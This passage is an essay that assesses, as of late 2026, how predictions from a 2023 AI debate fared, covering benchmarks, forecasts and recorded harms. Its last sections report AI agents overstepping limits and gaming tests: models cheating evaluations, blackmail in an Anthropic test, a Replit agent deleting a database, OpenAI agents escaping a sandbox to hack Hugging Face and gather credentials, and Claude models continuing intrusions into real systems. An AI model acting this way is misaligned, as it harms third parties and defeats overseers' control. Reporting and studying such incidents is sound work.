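The time horizon became harder to trust during 2026, as METR's figures for three models show. The figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

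| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

METR can find a model's limit only by using tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the data put almost no upper limit on its time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration that winter might be real or a statistical artefact. METR's January set also had only 31 long tasks, and people had completed just five of them under timed conditions. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, likewise warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12-hour figure literally. In May METR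 added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Several outsiders have re-examined the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to the first reasoning models look less impressive. Progress since then still looks impressive after the correction, because it took place mostly above 30 minutes.

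*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in METR's figures for how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those figures could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, even the doubling time could be wrong, and this possible bias remains unchecked.

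Others doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores every task, that no task involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the sample of people is too small and too closely connected to METR. Deborah Raji has questioned whether a task that takes longer is necessarily harder, and Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objected to measuring progress in human time. These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of an employee's work. They do little to support the claim that models have levelled off, since an unrealistic test can still show whether models are improving if the test stays the same.

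On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements that used much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Progress on automatically checkable tasks was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who criticised licensing in 2023, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and said the weak results did not surprise him.

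### A reported doubling of the pace at Anthropic

Two weeks earlier METR had reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The investigation relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

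Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a wider range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own models in research.

An index built from tests leaves out whatever the tests leave out, so the doubling applies to tasks that are easy to measure. The result also covers only one company and depends partly on three models that outsiders cannot use. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it was proprietary, and that METR relies on the company's cooperation for access. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the cause.

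This evidence is not enough to test whether progress has accelerated across the whole industry. But even METR's lowest estimate is 1.3 times the earlier pace, so the predicted plateau again did not appear in 2026.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from a known set of exceptions. It determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. No accepted proof existed, so none can have been in the training data. This is a much stronger test than an olympiad, where the problem setters already know the answers.

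Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was about 17 million lines long, too long for a person to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified it within a day.

A Lean proof can still mislead people if the code states a slightly different theorem from the one mathematicians care about, relies on a hidden, unproved assumption, or exploits a bug in the checking program. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the verifiers compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the statement matched the original hypothesis and found no extra assumptions. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

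The verifiers also ran several checking programs written independently of one another, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid argument. To guard against malicious code, the verifiers checked an inert copy of the proof, separate from Alpöge's original files.

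The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to pay. It requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, so that may change.

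Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards a promising approach, although he says it far outpaced him near the end. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much his guidance mattered. Even so, Claude supplied mathematics that its expert user could not fully follow and that turned out to be correct. The claim that models keep failing at problems absent from their training data was **not borne out** in 2026 either, by a much larger margin than in 2025.

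### Reliability and ordinary work

The sceptics have better evidence when the work is messier or the user needs a success rate above 50 per cent. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. The first figure was about twice that of GPT-5.2, while the second was only four minutes longer. The confidence intervals are too wide to show that reliability has stalled, but an employer who cannot check every result would have noticed little change.

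OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it estimates a rise from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

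These figures put the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work at roughly two to three hours. Eight months earlier, METR's tests had put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The two estimates involve different companies' models and different ways of judging success, but we would expect a gap of this size if Witkin's criticism is right. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. He disputes the speed of progress on real work but does not claim that progress has stopped.

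Work that AI agents appear to have completed can also need substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI attributed part of this problem to how tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

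Progress can also increase by less than activity does. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since, but the trial shows that self-reports can be wrong. The rest may come from work that AI speeds up less, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to run.

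Hanna and Bender's 2023 claim about office work was **partly borne out** at the end of both 2025 and 2026. AI systems complete many of the tasks they are given, which contradicts the first half of the claim, but people still have to check much of the output, which supports the second half.

### Whether the models understand

Scores on these tests cannot settle whether a model understands anything, because the two sides disagree about what understanding is. In 2020, Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller defined understanding language as connecting words with what a speaker means, which usually involves a world outside the text. They imagined a clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages. It can imitate one of them in small talk. But when the other is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks,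 the octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

By the story's definition, a system that learns only from text lacks meaning however well it performs, so no exam result can count against the claim. Current models also learn from images and from whether their code runs, so the definition no longer fits them exactly. The story also includes a forecast that the lack of meaning would show when something new came up. That forecast has failed in mathematics, but someone who accepts the definition can say that Claude proved a theorem without understanding it, just as Lean's checking programs can verify a proof without understanding it.

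Tests of reasoning have a similar problem, because they cannot show whether a model reasons until people agree on which performances would count as reasoning. In June 2025 another team at Apple asked reasoning models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. Accuracy collapsed as the number of discs grew, though the rules stayed the same. The team took this as evidence that the models do not really reason. Critics replied that even ten discs take 1,023 moves and that the same models could write a short program to solve the puzzle.

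Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, have mostly kept their views. Bender and Alex Hanna repeated their case in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*. In January 2026 Bender said that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). She was more worried about privacy, data centres' effect on the environment and chatbots' effect on mental health. Gebru argued in a 2024 paper with Émile Torres that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as the systems act more on their own. This objection becomes stronger as the models improve, unlike the comparison with a Magic 8 Ball.

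## Forecasting tournaments: who expected the progress that came

Hardly anyone in the 2023 dispute attached probabilities to their claims. The Future of Life Institute's phrase "sooner than many expected" could fit almost any date for human-level AI, so nobody can calculate its accuracy. Other people gave probabilities in tournaments and surveys with fixed questions and deadlines. In 2022, both superforecasters and experts greatly underestimated AI progress. Forecasts made since late 2024 have mostly been closer, though some predicted faster progress than occurred.

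### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

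Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of forecasting short-term questions. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to predict world events and picked the top 2 per cent each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The experts specialised in subjects relevant to existential risk.

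By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. They included questions on three AI benchmarks and on when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and answering "50 per cent" always scores 0.25. (The original version adds the squares for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

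Superforecasters gave olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3 per cent chance, so their Brier score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95. Experts gave it 8.6 per cent and score (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Both groups did badly. The experts' probability was almost four times as high, but their score is only slightly better because both groups were confident that the event would not happen.

The probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The Brier scores follow from these probabilities if we treat each result as a yes-or-no event and each group as a single forecaster.

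| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
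| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they were not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The forecasters made something closer to one large mistake, which appears four times in the table. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500.

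Across all 38 questions, the experts had no such advantage. On questions in their own fields, they were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

The climate questions help to explain this. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would capture almost twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters predicted, and both estimates were more than 30 times too high. So experts were more inclined to expect rapid change, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. The AI results therefore don't show that specialists are generally better at forecasting their own field.

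Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, though they easily beat a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how far AI would advance by the end of the year. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something "extremely bad", such as extinction, above 10 per cent. Epoch AI, which compared the forecasts with the results, described these views as fairly common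 within the AI safety community.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
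| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks and far too low only on Cybench. These forecasters had an easier job than the tournament's participants, because they were predicting one year ahead instead of nearly three and many knew about OpenAI's o3. But they still correctly expected such fast progress to continue.

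The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, while public concern, at 0.6 per cent, was less than a third of its median forecast. The level of public concern is relevant to the distraction claim because poll respondents had to choose one problem, which makes the poll a measure of competition for attention. If extinction warnings had come to dominate public worry, the figure should have been much higher.

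AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60 per cent chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are too few to conclude much, and OpenAI sets the ratings itself, but the weapons rating rose even though many respondents had doubted that AI would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

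*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, gave a much faster forecast. In it, AI systems take over coding early in 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, and that a story this detailed is bound to be less likely than a vague one. It is fairer to treat the scenario as a test of a fast timetable than as a forecast all its authors shared.

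AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace the group had predicted. The scenario had models solving 85 per cent of SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, up from 72 per cent, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions were also correct, including that coding agents would save people hours of work but remain unreliable.

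The 65 per cent figure is fairly uncertain. It averages the predictions by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power; a plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. Progress on METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success ran at 66 per cent of the predicted pace when compared with the graph first published, which contained an error, and at 104 per cent when compared with the trajectory the scenario's model implied. The low grade for AI's help with research came mostly from a lower estimate of how much it had helped to begin with, one of the scenario's authors wrote in a comment at Second Thoughts. But each overall average is below 100 per cent, so progress was slower than the scenario predicted.

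Progress had probably fallen further behind the scenario on time horizons in 2026. A timetable as fast as the scenario's implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. In May, METR estimated the 80% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching three weeks would take more than five doublings, and the rate METR had estimated for the years since 2023 allowed fewer than two by the end of the year.

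Some people predicted even faster progress. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also records a forecast that gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, but Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than 11 months after the deadline.

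### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a longer project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts in computing, economics, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against licensing in 2023, was a co-author.

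The median expert in that first report gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann proof arrived about 13 years before that deadline. The forecast was reasonable, but probably few of the people who gave it expected a solution as early as 2026.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts went out of date sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented below it that the test had only 15 problems,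 of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump is real but smaller than it looks.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters predicted in April and May 2026 that the longest 80% time horizon would reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. METR's figure for Mythos, published before the survey closed, was already close to that. By then, superforecasters expected faster progress on this measure than experts did, with a median date of 2028 for an eight-hour horizon, compared with 2030 for the experts.

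Both groups still expected artificial general intelligence much later than many people on the safety side did. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In 2023, Hinton gave a range for AI surpassing human intelligence that ended in 2043. But the panel's definition is demanding. A commercial system must outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's record on benchmarks is a reason to suspect its dates are too late, though a model can pass many tests without meeting that definition.

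A July analysis by the institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions, and in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports.

The safety side's claim that capabilities would rise faster than most forecasters expected was **borne out** on benchmarks by the end of 2025, and again in 2026. The tournament is an imperfect test of a claim made in 2023, because its participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Someone making the same forecasts in May 2023 would have seen GPT-4 and been less surprised by later progress. The participants were also not the people in the dispute, so the experts' 8.6 per cent does not measure Hinton's foresight or Bender's.

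### From benchmark scores to extinction

The tournament doesn't show that people who expected fast progress deserve more trust about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Epoch AI found something similar among the people who forecast 2025, where those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. One weakness of the tournament result is that it rests on questions about hydrogen as well as AI. The handful of AI questions would be too few on their own to identify who forecast AI best.

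Even a perfect record of predicting benchmark scores would leave most of the extinction argument untested. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might both see a 20 per cent chance of extremely capable AI by some date. The first thinks such AI would have a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the second thinks 0.5 per cent, so their overall estimates are 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent. If rapid progress persuades both of them to raise the 20 per cent to 80, their overall estimates become 20 per cent and 0.4 per cent, which still differ by a factor of 50. Benchmark scores are evidence about how capable AI will become, but the two forecasters disagree about what it would then do and whether anyone could stop it.

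In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts on the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Expecting rapid progress is therefore a reason to worry more about such a catastrophe, but not to consider it likely. The experts also expected large benefits from rapid progress. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

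None of these forecasts can yet test whether the extinction warnings were right. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. Smaller disasters may provide evidence sooner. The panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave it 70 per cent. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035.

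## Recorded harms and incidents: which dangers appeared

AI developers have disclosed nothing close to the kind of disaster that the expert panel forecast. The leading laboratories' recent incident reports include no widespread deaths and no damage over $1 billion, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm Baker Botts. Courts, police files and company reports contain plenty of evidence of smaller harms in the three years after the dispute.

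### Harms the critics said were already happening

DAIR's reply to the pause letter listed stolen data, exploited workers, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Bender and Hanna, in Scientific American, added wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. The critics were describing harms that already existed in 2023, so they would have been wrong only if those harms had proved rare, exaggerated or short-lived.

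The best record of stolen data is the settlement in which Anthropic agreed, in September 2025, to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. Judge William Alsup had ruled in June that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days after that ruling, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case, though he suggested that authors with better evidence of lost sales could win.

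The critics were right that companies had taken books without paying, but these judges did not treat training itself as theft. The settlement cost Anthropic less than 1 per cent of the $183 billion at which investors had just valued it, though a small competitor could not have survived the same bill.

Sexual deepfakes became far easier to make. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. These totals are rough because the group extrapolated them from a sample of 20,000 images. xAI restricted the feature in January after regulators in several countries opened investigations. Legislators also did more about this harm than any other, with the Take It Down Act in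 the United States and a new British offence of creating such images.

Known wrongful arrests involving face recognition are few but well documented. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after face-recognition software matched her to the suspect. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight Americans wrongly arrested after such a match. Police often don't tell defendants that they used the software, so this count is a minimum. Detroit paid $300,000 to another of the eight, Robert Williams, and agreed in 2024 to stop arresting people based on a match alone.

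The main test of discrimination in hiring software is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, the personnel-software company that had supported California's discrimination bill. Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and they all rejected him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 or over join his age-discrimination claim. That group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. The rulings let the case go ahead but didn't decide whether the software discriminates.

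The evidence on data workers is mostly journalism and testimony. In January 2023 *Time* reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, to help OpenAI train ChatGPT to avoid such material. In a Kenyan lawsuit against Meta and the same contractor, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 Facebook moderators. Their work was similar enough to labelling text for a chatbot to make the critics' claim about trauma credible, but the diagnoses don't show how many AI data workers are ill.

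The critics were right that ownership of money and hardware would become concentrated, but less right about use of the models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, up from 40 per cent in 2019, and that three-quarters of the total was in the United States. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, became the first company worth $5 trillion that October. Access to models spread in the same years, as DeepSeek and others gave away models nearly as good as the best closed ones.

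At the end of 2025, the critics' claim that these harms were real and continuing was **borne out**, although the courts had not yet decided how much discrimination hiring software causes. The Grok images strengthened the evidence for the claim in 2026.

### The 2024 elections

Of the predicted harms, AI disinformation in elections fell furthest short of expectations. Both sides had worried about this. DAIR warned that synthetic media endangered the "information ecosystem", and the pause letter asked whether machines should flood it with propaganda. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. About half the world's population lived in countries that would vote that year.

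In one case in January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Federal regulators fined the consultant responsible $6 million. Biden still won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

Kapoor and Narayanan later examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, where campaigns had used AI for things like translation or obvious satire. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and its checkers can't have recognised every fake, but the figure is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's findings.

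The fear that deepfakes would swing the 2024 elections did not come true. Bender and Hanna made a different claim, that synthetic text would gradually make trustworthy sources harder to find and to trust. Counting viral fakes cannot test that claim.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

By the end of 2025, the use of AI for hacking was the best documented of the dangers that worried AI safety researchers. In August Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand ransoms. In November it reported an espionage campaign in which a group that it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them.

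Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the espionage campaign, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic's estimate needs some caution because the company sells AI for cyber defence, and outside security experts complained that its report gave them too little technical detail to check. The prediction that AI would be misused in cyberattacks was still **borne out** by the end of 2025, though the worse fear of attacks that kill people on a mass scale was not.

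Evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. The best comes from a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks relevant to working with viruses. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. On the main measure, finishing a core set of tasks, four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, compared with five of the 76 in the other group, which was not a significant difference.

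Only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial tested novices with the models of mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists or newer models.

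The trial is evidence against reading OpenAI's raised danger rating to mean that a chatbot had already turned amateurs into capable virologists. The broader prediction that AI will help someone make a biological weapon **cannot be tested** at either date.

### From tests to real systems

AI safety researchers also predicted that AI systems would act against their developers' wishes. At the end of 2025, most of the evidence for this came from tests. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* describes models that cheated in METR's evaluations even though their written reasoning showed awareness that users would not want it. In June 2025, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and it knew of no such case in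 real use.

In one real case in July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. He later recovered the data. Because there were so few victims outside tests, the prediction was only **partly borne out** by the end of that year.

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intruder in its internal systems. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but it did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had carried out the attack.

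OpenAI gave its models a difficult hacking test, with reduced safeguards and, supposedly, no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got onto the internet and looked for solutions to the test in other companies' systems. They also set up a message board, although they were meant to work separately. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

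The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. The only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models its users download.

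The company's disclosure does not give the cost of the damage. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials, bring in outside specialists and report the intrusion to the police. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking, so its staff used an open model instead. This is a helpful example for LeCun and others who feared in 2023 that regulation would eliminate open models.

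OpenAI quarantined the main model involved and delayed some training runs. It might have avoided the incident, because one of its teams had noticed an agent using the message board in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed signals.

Part of the breach matches what AI safety researchers had predicted. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway. Others abandoned their own tasks to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which resembles safety researchers' long-standing prediction that systems with very different goals will tend to acquire power because it helps achieve nearly any goal.

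OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded similar cheating, and partly to agents that rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The attack on Hugging Face did not raise their score. The agents were pursuing a test result rather than power for its own sake. OpenAI began stopping the test on the day its security alert led it to them.

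### What other developers found

The breach led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. In each run, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

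| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials and several hundred rows of a company's live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a harmful package it had published, including a security company's | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
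| An internal research model | One company's web application | Stopped |

Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for the third case but too generous for the first. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing, so the cases might have gone undetected without the review.

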